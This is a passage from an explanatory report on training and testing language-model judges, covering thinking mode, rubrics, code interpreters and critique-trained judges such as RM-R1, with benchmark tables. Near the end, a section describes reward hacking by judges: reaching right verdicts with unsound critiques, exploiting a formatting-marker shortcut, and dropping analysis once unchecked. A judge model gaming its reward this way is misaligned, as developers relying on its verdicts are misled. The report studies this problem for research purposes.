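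Thinking also made the verdicts more consistent. On a sample of pairs, the 4B judge gave the same verdict in both orders 76.4% of the time without thinking and 96.4% of the time with it. Under JudgeBench's strict rule, the judge would lose about 12 points without thinking and 2 with it, which would widen the gap between the modes by 10 points. When Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the judge kept its verdict on 95.5% of Reasoning pairs with thinking and 84.5% without it.

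The smallest judge (0.6B) did better with thinking on, but it also failed more often to give a verdict in the required format, on 13.9% of the Reasoning pairs against 7.5% with thinking off. If Jayarao and colleagues counted those failures as wrong, the judge with thinking on was right on about 82% of the remaining pairs.

### Reference answers and rubrics

A judge given a reference answer can compare a solution's result with one that is probably correct, instead of working out for itself whether the solution is right. The reference added 8.6 points for both the 1.7B and the 4B judge, less than half of what thinking added. The 0.6B judge stayed at chance even though it gave a properly formatted verdict on every pair in this setting, so it seems to have been unable to use the reference at all.

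References have limits even for more capable judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets some problems wrong, and even a correct program it writes may look so different from both candidates that it would be little help in finding a bug of one or two tokens. The computation figure of 1.6 also leaves out the computation a stronger model uses to write the reference. Jayarao and colleagues did not combine a reference with thinking mode, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

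The pattern is different on RewardBench's Safety section, where the better answer depends on a policy, such as when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. Thinking mode added only 0.3, 0.1 and 3.5 points for the three judges, in order of size. A rubric describing a good refusal (clear, brief, free of harmful detail) raised the 1.7B judge from 71.6% to 84.5% and the 4B judge from 84.2% to 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that rubrics helped at every size, but in their results the rubric lowered the 0.6B judge from 47.8% to 44.0%.

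Rubrics did almost nothing to help the judge on mathematics and code. The mathematics rubric told the judge to check that each step was valid and that the final result followed. A judge trying to find the correct solution would presumably make these checks anyway, and it needs help with the calculation instead. A safety rubric, by contrast, contains rules that the judge could not have worked out from the question.

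Showing a judge the answering model's reasoning along with its answer can mislead the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested this on factual questions and mathematics. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges could use the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but convincing reasoning misled them too. Unlike an independent reference, a candidate's reasoning usually supports its answer whether or not the answer is right.

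### Whether switching thinking off is a fair test

With thinking switched off, a model trained mainly to think might judge worse than a model built to answer directly. The comparison would then overstate what reasoning adds.

The handicap is extreme for models that always think. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, compares a quick verdict of at most 10 tokens with a reasoned one of up to 8,192. An always-thinking model spends all ten tokens on the beginning of its reasoning and never reaches a verdict, so its quick score doesn't measure how well it judges. Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off, and with it off, the 4B judge failed to give a usable verdict on only 0.7% of the Reasoning pairs.

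Based on the computation that Jayarao and colleagues report for reading and writing, the 4B judge still wrote roughly 0.3 tokens for every token it read with thinking off, far more than a bare verdict needs. With thinking on, it wrote about two. The experiment therefore compares a short comment with a long trace.

A better-trained model may benefit more from writing out its reasoning without thinking mode. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Instruct-2507, a later 4B release of Qwen3, without thinking mode. The prompt for judging without tools asks for written reasoning before the verdict. This judge was right on 90.6% of RewardBench's Reasoning pairs. That is 9 to 13 points above the older 4B model with thinking off, depending on whether the mathematics pairs get extra weight, and about 6 points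 below the older model with thinking on.

The models and prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the 19-point gain comes from the older model's weak replies in quick mode. Long reasoning still has a smaller advantage.

### Whether familiar problems inflate the gain

The contamination of RewardBench's mathematics pairs would not necessarily distort the comparison between thinking on and thinking off. A judge that had memorised which solution was right would benefit in both modes, so the advantage would cancel out.

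A thinking judge has room to solve the problem before looking at the candidates, and it may recall a solution that it saw in training. A judge that writes only a short comment has less chance to do so, so some of the gain from thinking could come from recall. The estimated 30-point gain in mathematics, against 8 in code, fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the mathematics pairs take more work to judge.

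Jayarao and colleagues also ran the 4B judge on a fifth of M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench. Thinking raised average accuracy on the Reasoning pairs from 73.3% to 93.6%. Accuracy rose in all 23 language versions, with gains ranging from 14 points in Portuguese to 27 in Korean. Translation doesn't rule out contamination, though, because a model trained on a problem in English may recognise it in Korean.

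In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, keeping the prompt and sampling temperature the same. They ran the judges on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. On all three, thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, while judgments about safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. RewardBench 2's mathematics questions were new, so recall of PRM800K cannot account for the whole pattern.

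The size of the gain is less certain on hard code. On CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues measured 65.6% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, averaged over three tasks, and 71.2% on the task of choosing between two programs. Xu and colleagues got 60.8% for the same model with thinking off. The gap of 5 to 10 points is approximate because the two studies used different prompts and Xu and colleagues showed each pair in only one randomly chosen order. It is at most about half the gain on RewardBench's Reasoning section.

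### How much reasoning is enough

Before thinking modes became common, developers got judges to reason by asking for it in the prompt. Using GPT-4o as the judge on JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only which answer was better with their standard prompt, which has the judge write its own solution first. With the standard prompt, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.0% on mathematics but fell from 61.9% to 59.5% on coding.

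With the fuller prompt, GPT-4o judged 42 of 56 mathematics pairs correctly, up from 37, and 25 of 42 coding pairs, down from 26. The evidence for the mathematics gain is strongest if the two prompts led to different results on only five pairs, all in favour of the fuller prompt. Chance alone would then favour the fuller prompt on all five with probability 1 in 32, or favour either prompt on all five with probability 1 in 16. If the results differed on more pairs, the evidence is weaker. Over all 350 pairs, the fuller prompt gained 20. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the fuller prompt has the judge both write its own reference answer and analyse the candidates.

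Tan and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning and kept the prompt the same. OpenAI's o3-mini has three effort settings, and higher settings make it reason longer before it replies.

| Subject (number of pairs) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (42) | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Mathematics (56) | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Other reasoning (98) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
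| General knowledge (154) | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |

The rise in coding is unlikely to be luck. At high effort o3-mini got every pair right, including the seven it got wrong at low effort, and chance alone would make all seven differences favour the same effort level only about once in 64 tries. The rise in mathematics is only two pairs and could easily be luck. The largest jump was in the other reasoning tasks, which include logic puzzles, where o3-mini got 17 more pairs right at medium effort than at low.

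GPT-4o's coding score did not improve with written analysis, but o3-mini's clearly improved with more reasoning. This is consistent with the gap on CodeJudgeBench between judges that write ordinary analysis and models trained to reason, which write longer traces.

More reasoning does not always make a judge more accurate. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs. The model used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and about 10,400 at its high setting, and the cost of grading all 200 rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the reference grades 84.0% of the time at both settings, although ten individual verdicts changed.

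In the same work, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was tested on a separate sample of proofs, and its agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Minimal effort gives a model very little room to check a proof, whereas Gemini's default already allowed a fairly long analysis. The results are consistent with agreement rising steeply at first and then levelling off as effort increases, but two models tested on different samples are not enough to establish this pattern.

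A long trace may also be a sign of a less accurate judge. Qwen3's 0.6B judge wrote traces about 70% longer than the 4B judge's on the Reasoning pairs, judging by the computation used to generate them, and it was 26 points less accurate.

Longer reasoning sometimes makes a verdict worse. Zhang and colleagues (2026) read individual cases and found that reasoning was redundant when surface cues made the better answer obvious, and harmful when the judge broadened the question to include irrelevant considerations. They then trained a small neural network to decide, from each question and its two answers, whether to switch thinking on. On data like its training data, this system matched the judge that always thinks, and often beat it, with about half the computation. It can only beat that judge if thinking spoils some verdicts that the judge gets right without it.

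Estimates of how much computation thinking adds depend on what they include. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking took less than twice the computation on average across RewardBench, but 2.5 to 4.3 times as much on mathematics and code. These figures include reading the prompt, which made up about three-quarters of the 4B judge's computation with thinking off. Its computation for writing alone rose more than sevenfold. Models can read a prompt in parallel but write one token at a time, so the increase in waiting time is probably closer to sevenfold. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead, and found that with thinking on, the 4B judge used 3.4 times as many on a set of safety questions and 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions.

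### Letting the judge run code

Some checks that are hard to do in written reasoning are trivial in code. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in text, counted 23 Os in the first answer and 20 in the second and concluded that both had failed. It then chose the second, partly for having more Os, which contradicted its own counts. Xu and colleagues' own judge wrote a few lines of Python that counted 58 and 60 and found that the second answer was not all in capitals, so it chose the first.

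TIR-Judge can run Python code while it judges. It writes some reasoning and a block of code, an interpreter runs the code, and the output goes back into the judge's text. The judge continues from there and can call the interpreter again before giving its verdict. Training rewards up to three calls. The judge can use the code to recalculate a step in a solution or to run a candidate program on test inputs.

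Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge with reinforcement learning on about 26,000 items covering mathematics, code, instruction following, general helpfulness and safety. They removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words with the benchmarks. The judge makes eight attempts at each item, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the average of the eight. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct, the output has the right format and the code runs without errors within the call limit. A correct verdict that fails on format or code earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. On safety and helpfulness items, the judge gets full credit only if it doesn't use the interpreter, which discourages pointless calls.

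A model that starts out writing poor code learns slowly from such rewards, so Xu and colleagues tried two ways of preparing the judge. In the "Distill" version, the judge first imitated about 10,000 successful examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Zero" version used no teacher. After a first round of reinforcement learning, they sampled the judge's own attempts, kept the correct ones with the fewest interpreter calls, trained the original model to imitate them, and repeated the reinforcement learning.

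The table compares Qwen3-8B with thinking off, the same model with an interpreter but no further training, and the 8B Zero version. The judges chose between two answers in every test.

| Task | No interpreter | Interpreter, untrained | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 82.9% | 82.4% | 91.9% |
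| Python exercises (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Code (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 61.6% | 60.8% | 69.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 88.6% | 88.3% | 93.9% |

Before training, adding an interpreter helped in one kind of mathematics and hurt on code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, also had mixed results, and Xu and colleagues report that it sometimes called the interpreter too many times and never finished. After training, gains were largest on checkable instructions, which mostly require counting and matching, followed by mathematics. The gains on code were 7 to 11 points, perhaps smaller than one would expect from a judge that can run the programs. Running a program exposes a bug only if the judge thinks of an input that triggers it and knows what the output should be.

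Some of the improvement comes from the training rather than the interpreter. The safety score rose by 5 points even though the rewards discouraged the judge from running code on safety items. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution disabled. The judge with the interpreter was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety.

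Code can also mislead a judge. In one failure, TIR-Judge had to check whether an answer contained a numbered list. It wrote a pattern that looked for a number followed by a capital letter, but the answer had formatting marks between the two. The code reported zero list items in an answer that had seven, and the judge gave it the lowest possible score. The word count was also slightly off. The judge could have counted the list items correctly by reading the answer.

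The first column of the table is a weak baseline for the interpreter, because Xu and colleagues kept thinking off. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B did about as well on CodeJudgeBench as TIR-Judge-Zero. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 94.4% with 4 billion parameters and 95.7% with 8 billion, while the plain 4B Qwen3 with thinking on reached 96.1% in Jayarao and colleagues' tests. Thinking mode alone therefore brought similar gains on these tests, without any training as a judge.

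The interpreter's best result was on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions, in the one-of-four format. TIR-Judge-Zero scored 86.4% with 4 billion parameters and 84.1% with 8 billion, compared with 81.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.9% for Claude Opus 4. The Distill versions scored 78.1% and 72.7%. The Zero versions' lead over Gemini is within the margin of error, but their lead over Claude Opus 4 is probably real.

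## Judges trained to write critiques

The Qwen3 judges that gained so much from thinking mode had no special training in judging. Many developers do train models to write critiques, and their main obstacle is a lack of critiques to train on. An answer key or a set of unit tests can label an answer right or wrong but gives no explanation of what is wrong with it, so a developer may have thousands of labelled answers and no critiques.

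### Imitating critiques that reach the right verdict

For *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the missing critiques. They started with the roughly 7,200 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker compared the final answers with the key. The same model then critiqued a sample of up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem, going step by step and ending each critique with "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer was correct.

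Zhang and colleagues discarded every critique whose verdict disagreed with the label. This filter is weak by itself, because a critic that guesses will pass it half the time. If a critic understands 30 of every 100 solutions and guesses on the other 70, about 65 of its critiques will pass, and about 35 of those will be lucky guesses.

To get better critiques, Zhang and colleagues also gave Gemini a solution that had reached the right answer and told it to use this reference to find any faulty step. If the reference lets Gemini understand 80 of 100 solutions, for example, about 90 critiques pass, only 10 of them by luck. These numbers are invented, but the team did find that judges trained on reference-guided critiques were clearly better. The judge never sees the reference, in training or in use.

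Because automatic labels are sometimes wrong, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution's critiques only if more than half of them agreed with the checker.

The judge is trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Given a problem and a solution, it learns to predict the stored critique and its final "Yes" or "No" one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues used Google's small open Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and balanced the data so that half the solutions were correct. Mixing in some correct solutions for the model to imitate as a solver made the judges more accurate on every task tested, but adding too many lowered accuracy again. Training on critiques also made the models better at producing correct solutions.

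### Averaging over several critiques

The judge's score for a solution is its probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled critiques. A made-up example with four critiques shows the effect:

| Solution | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Critique 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The third critique of the wrong solution misses the error, and the third critique of the correct solution reports an error that isn't there. If the judge wrote only one critique per solution, it would rank the wrong solution higher in 4 of the 16 possible pairs of critiques. Averaging the scores from all the critiques ranks the two solutions correctly.

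Voting barely helped the small Qwen3 judges with thinking off, but averaging helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests. With all three Gemma models, averaging over two sampled critiques was enough to beat the single most likely critique. An average of probabilities also separates solutions more finely than a count of votes, which is useful for ranking many candidates.

### How much the critiques improved selection

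Zhang and colleagues tested their judges mainly by best-of-N, in which the judge picks one of N attempts at a problem. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems in one attempt and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter judge trained on critiques picked from 16 attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share solved rose from 28% to 44.6% when the judge, with no further training, picked from 32 attempts.

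These gains combine the benefit of sampling many solutions with the benefit of the critiques. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues had other methods choose among the same solutions:

- a scalar model of the same size, trained to classify solutions as right or wrong
- Gemini 1.0 Pro itself, writing 32 critiques per solution with no training as a judge
- a verifier trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse solutions
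- self-consistency, which uses no judge and takes the most common final answer

The critique-writing judge did better than all four on both GSM8K and MATH. It beat Gemini even though Gemini is the more capable model and had written the critiques the judge learned from. On MATH, it needed about 5 candidate solutions to match the scalar model's result with 32.

The clearest figures for the scalar model come from the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set covering many subjects. Both judges had trained only on grade-school problems.

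| MMLU subject | One attempt | Scalar model selects | Critique-writing model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement on these questions came from having a judge choose the answer, even without critiques. In abstract algebra, the scalar model accounted for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained, and critiques added the other 3.5. Critiques helped more in harder subjects, which fits the idea that the cues a scalar model learns transfer poorly to unfamiliar mathematics.

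Zhang and colleagues also trained a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, without writing a critique. It did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so the gain comes from the critique rather than from replacing a number with a word. Writing critiques takes much more computation, though. Choosing among 32 solutions with 32 critiques each requires 1,024 critiques per problem, although on college mathematics a single critique per solution could beat the scalar model.

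A program can write flawless training critiques for two artificial tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. A judge with only 2 billion parameters, trained on such critiques for lists of two to four words, chose among sampled answers for longer lists almost as well as a perfect judge. Choosing answers with this judge raised the average share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%. Most of the remaining failures were lists for which no sampled answer was right.

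### Other critics from 2024 and judges of single steps

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with two other critics from 2024. OpenAI's CriticGPT wrote critiques of code, and its training depended on people and on a scalar reward model. Critique-out-Loud wrote a critique, then passed it to an added output layer that returned a score. Its training critiques came from a much more capable language model, and nobody filtered them for correctness. Zhang and colleagues argue that such training would produce poor critiques on reasoning tasks. Critique-out-Loud still scored 92% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, but high scores there are weak evidence.

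Other researchers train process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. These models give more detailed feedback, but many depend on people to label individual steps, which is slow and limits the model to one subject. Zhang and colleagues' judge also marks each step, but only the final "Yes" or "No" determines its score. Its training drops critiques with wrong verdicts but doesn't otherwise check whether the marks on individual steps are right.

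### Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a judge without example critiques. The judge writes its own, and the training algorithm rewards it only for reaching the right verdict. In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads a question and two answers, writes an analysis and picks the better answer. It earns +1 if its pick matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

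The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same item, seven in RM-R1. If five pick the right answer (reward +1) and two the wrong one (reward −1), the average reward is 3/7, or 0.43, and the standard deviation is 0.90. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +0.63 for each correct attempt and −1.58 for each incorrect one. It then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the incorrect ones less likely. If all seven attempts agree, the differences are zero and the item has no effect on the judge's training.

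The critique has no label of its own, but training still changes it, because the algorithm adjusts all the text leading up to the verdict. If critiques that recalculate a sum end in correct verdicts more often than critiques that praise the layout, recalculation becomes more common. Training needs only a label for the verdict, which an answer key or a set of unit tests can provide.

Chen and colleagues also instructed RM-R1 to first decide whether the question is a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself, then compares the candidates with its solution. For a chat task, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them.

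RM-R1 models that started from an ordinary chat model were trained to imitate about 8,700 critiques before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote the critiques, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues gave those critiques to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct verdicts, and o3 wrote new critiques that reached them.

The first stage, imitation, did little for mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of a 32-billion-parameter judge from Qwen2.5. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, the original chat model scored 86.3%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 94.4%, and adding the instructions for sorting and solving tasks raised it to 96.3%. The full method, which also includes imitation, scored 95.2%. Imitation helped mainly on ordinary chat questions, where the score rose from 92.3% to 95.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude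 that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, which is fair for the benchmark as a whole but not for its reasoning questions.

They also offer a theoretical reason to follow imitation with reinforcement learning. Developers usually keep only good critiques for a model to imitate. Suppose a shallow cue, such as which answer is longer, and real correctness point to different answers in 10% of the good critiques and 40% of the bad ones. If half of all critiques are good, the two conflict in 25% of cases, but a model that sees only the good ones sees a conflict in 10%, so it gets less practice at ignoring the cue. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes both good and bad critiques and trains on the conflicts in both. The argument depends on conflicts being more common among bad critiques, which is plausible.

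### RM-R1 on mathematics and code

Some RM-R1 models started from Qwen2.5 chat models, and others from versions of Qwen2.5 already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The second group went straight to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report the scores below.

| Judge | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | RewardBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | 65.6% | 56.8% | 99.1% |
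| GPT-4o (chat model) | 67.5% | 63.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (chat model) | 73.9% | 63.7% | 92.0% |
| JudgeLRM-7B (trained critic) | 59.9% | 51.9% | 73.6% |
| RM-R1-7B, from chat model | 67.0% | 54.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-R1-14B, from chat model | 75.4% | 60.6% | 92.0% |
| RM-R1-32B, from chat model | 80.2% | 66.8% | 95.2% |
| RM-R1-7B, from R1 imitator | 83.9% | 56.2% | 87.0% |
| RM-R1-14B, from R1 imitator | 90.5% | 69.5% | 95.5% |
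| RM-R1-32B, from R1 imitator | 91.8% | 74.1% | 96.8% |

On RM-Bench, where style doesn't reveal the right answer, the best RM-R1 model beat the best scalar model in the table by 26 points in mathematics and 17 in code. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench.

The starting point made a large difference. In mathematics, the 7B judge that began as an R1 imitator outscored the 32B judge that began as a chat model, though it was 10 points behind on code. Both groups then had similar training as judges, so much of the mathematical skill was probably there at the start. On CodeJudgeBench, RM-R1's 32B model scored below the model it was trained from, which also suggests that much of a judge's skill comes from its starting model.

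The training data may also help explain the weaker results on code. Of about 72,000 pairs, 8,000 come from a dedicated code dataset built by inserting bugs into working programs. A judge that learns to spot planted bugs may miss the errors that strong models make on contest problems.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same 32B chat model on the same data to output only the verdict, without reasoning. It scored 90.9% on RewardBench and 75.4% on RM-Bench over all subjects, against 91.4% and 79.1% for RM-R1. The largest gap was on RMB, a benchmark about helpfulness and harmlessness, where RM-R1 scored 73.0% and the verdict-only model 65.9%. So when the model, the data and the amount of training are similar, writing an analysis adds between half a point and seven points, far less than a comparison of RM-R1 with older scalar models would suggest. The overall scores don't show how much of the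 3.7-point gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code.

Longer analyses also helped. Chen and colleagues trained versions of the 14B R1 imitator with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and tested each with the limit used in its training. Average accuracy over the three benchmarks rose with the limit.

### JudgeLRM and questions that need reasoning

A separate team, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained two smaller judges with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their judge gives each of the two answers a score from 1 to 10, and the training data contain reference scores from GPT-4. The reward has four parts:

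| What the judge does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Uses the required format | +1 (penalties of −0.5 or −1 for errors) |
| Ranks the answers as the reference does | +2 (−1.5 if not) |
| Gives scores close to the reference | +1 for an exact match, +0.6 if the two scores are off by 2 or less in total |
| Separates the answers at least as widely as the reference | +0.2 |

The last two parts apply in full only when the ranking is right. If GPT-4's scores were 3 and 8, a judge that answers 2 and 9 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, while one that answers 6 and 5 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. As in RM-R1, the reward does not depend on the critique's content, but it uses more than the choice of winner. When Chen and colleagues removed the parts for closeness and separation, the 7B judge's F1 score, a measure of agreement with human labels, fell from 75.1 to 70.4. Adding a bonus for analyses longer than 120 tokens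 also lowered it, to 71.3.

Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of this training grew with the share of questions that need reasoning to judge. They sorted the questions in PandaLM, a test set with human labels, into five groups by the kind of app they resembled. They used a prompt to rate how much reasoning each judgment needed, from 1 to 10, and counted ratings of 5 or more as needing reasoning. The table compares JudgeLRM-7B with a model of the same size trained by supervised learning.

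| Question group | Share needing reasoning | Gain over supervised judge (F1) | Gain over untrained model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and productivity | 6.7% | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 2.3 | 16.4 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 4.5 | 10.1 |

The gain from reinforcement learning over the supervised judge rises very regularly with the share of questions that need reasoning, by about 2 points for every 10 percentage points. The gain over the untrained model tends to be smaller in the groups that need more reasoning. Supervised training therefore helped least in the groups that needed the most reasoning, and reinforcement learning made up some of the shortfall.

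The evidence is also thin. The line runs through five points, and only about 140 of the 702 questions count as needing reasoning, including seven in the office group. The ratings can also be wrong. One question asks for a solution to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the two answers are x = 2 and x = 0. It is rated 3, meaning no reasoning needed, although judging the answers takes some work. The explanation for the rating treats x = 2 as correct, but the left side equals −20 there. The only real solution is x = 4, so both answers are wrong, and all three human annotators rated them a tie.

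None of the five groups consists of mathematics or code. The closest test in Chen and colleagues' paper is a set of 35 PandaLM questions linked to Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service. JudgeLRM-7B judged 21 correctly, against 17 for the supervised judge and 16 for the untrained model, but a difference of four or five questions out of 35 could easily be due to chance. On RM-Bench, JudgeLRM-7B scored close to chance on code and below several scalar models in mathematics. It was trained on general instructions and GPT-4's judgments of the answers, and its ability to reason about preferences evidently did not carry over to checking calculations and programs.

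### Reading the answers twice

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning judges spread their attention over too many criteria. They had GPT-4o sort the sentences of one 32-billion-parameter judge's critiques by topic, and found that only about a quarter of the text on code problems dealt with whether the program worked. Much of the rest covered criteria such as clarity and relevance.

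The branch-and-rethink model judges in two turns. In the first, it chooses one to three criteria from a fixed list that includes logical reasoning, computational precision and implementation, and notes possible faults in each answer. In the second, it rereads both answers with those notes and picks the better one. On RM-Bench, it chose an average of 2.5 criteria per question and included implementation on 94% of the code questions.

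The reward again depends on the final verdict. A correct verdict earns 0, a wrong one earns −10, and an output that breaks the required format earns −100. Jiao and colleagues give both turns the same reward, so they need no labels for the criteria or the notes.

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, rewards of 0 and −10 have the same effect as +1 and −1 if every attempt follows the format. This changes when an attempt breaks the format. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0, −10 and −100, where the last is the format penalty. The average is −27.5, and after rescaling the two correct attempts get about +0.65, the well-formatted wrong one +0.42 and the badly formatted one −1.72. GRPO can therefore encourage a wrong verdict when another attempt in the group breaks the format. Such groups become rare once the judge has learned the format, and the verdict alone then usually determines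 the reward.

Jiao and colleagues' 8B model scored 85.0% on RM-Bench and their 14B model scored 85.9%, averaged over chat, safety, mathematics and code. The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9%. These averages don't show whether the lead comes from mathematics and code or from chat and safety. Part of the lead probably comes from newer starting models, since Jiao and colleagues began with Qwen3. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, with thinking off and no training as a judge, scored 82.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, compared with 80.2% for the 32B RM-R1 judge that began as a chat model.

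Comparisons between versions of the same model are better evidence for the two-turn design. Jiao and colleagues tried a version that did everything in one turn, one that stopped after choosing criteria and noting faults, and one that reread the answers without any notes. All three did somewhat worse, and removing the second turn caused the largest drop, 3.7 points on RMB for the 14B model. Adding a third or fourth turn also lowered accuracy. Jiao and colleagues suspect that the extra turns lead the judge to invent errors, which would fit the finding that more reasoning sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

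The 8B model takes 9.5 seconds per comparison on two high-end Nvidia chips, about as long as the 32B RM-R1 judge, which takes 10.3 seconds. A 7B scalar model takes 0.015 seconds, so it could make over 600 comparisons in the time the 8B model makes one.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

All of these methods check only the verdict, not the critique, so a judge can reach the right verdict with faulty reasoning. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples contains such a mistake. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds 4 + 2 + 1.5 to get 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%, mixing minutes with hours. The correct answer is 1.5/7.5, or 20%.

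The scalar model gives this solution 0.84, and the critique-writing judge gives it 0.25 on average. The judge's verdict is right, and the critique that Zhang and colleagues print correctly identifies the mixed units in the last step. But it also wrongly marks the addition as incorrect, on the grounds that the editing time should be in hours, although the solution had already converted it. A person using the critique to correct the solution would waste time on a correct step.

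Reinforcement learning gives a lucky critique the same reward as a sound one. Suppose that a judge finds the real error in 40% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, and that half of its guesses are right. It picks the right answer 70% of the time, but in three of every seven successful attempts it has not found the error. Training still favours sound critiques on average, because they always succeed and guesses succeed only half the time.

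The average no longer protects the judge if a shortcut works almost as well as sound reasoning. Chen and colleagues found such a shortcut while preparing RM-R1's data. One source, mostly mathematics and code, made up about 30% of a popular collection of preference pairs. Its rejected answers always contained a formatting marker that its accepted answers never had. A judge trained on those pairs could be right every time by looking for the marker, regardless of what its critiques contained. They removed the whole source. They could do this because the marker was easy to see, but a subtler difference in style would give a judge the same shortcut.

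A judge may also stop writing critiques. When Jiao and colleagues removed the format check from their training, the model learned to skip the analysis and output only its final choice. The reward then depended only on that choice, so training encouraged analysis only if it made the choice more accurate.

The critiques that judges imitate can have a similar weakness. In RM-R1's first stage, o3 already had the correct verdict when it repaired a failed critique, so it may have given a plausible reason for the verdict instead of the real one. The reference solution in Zhang and colleagues' method is safer in this respect, because it gives the critic a worked calculation to compare with, and the critic still has to locate the error.

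The direct remedy is to score the critique as well as the verdict, which requires some standard for a good critique. Jiao and colleagues tried a simple form of this by giving the first turn its own reward, calculated indirectly from what followed. This nearly doubled the computation required, and the rewards were too rare and erratic for stable training. For mathematics, human labels for each step would supply a standard, but reinforcement learning on verdicts was meant to avoid the expense of collecting them.

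## How closely judging ability follows solving ability

JudgeBench's standard prompt has the judge write its own solution before it looks at the candidates. The judge can then pick the candidate that agrees with its own answer. If it does this, its accuracy depends on how often it solves the problem and how often it still picks the correct candidate when it fails.

### A judge that matches its own answer

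As an illustration, take an invented judge that sees one right and one wrong answer to a mathematics problem. With probability p it solves the problem correctly, finds that the right candidate agrees with it, and picks that candidate. When its own answer is wrong, that answer matches the wrong candidate with probability m, and the judge picks the wrong candidate. Otherwise its answer matches neither candidate, so it guesses and is right half the time:

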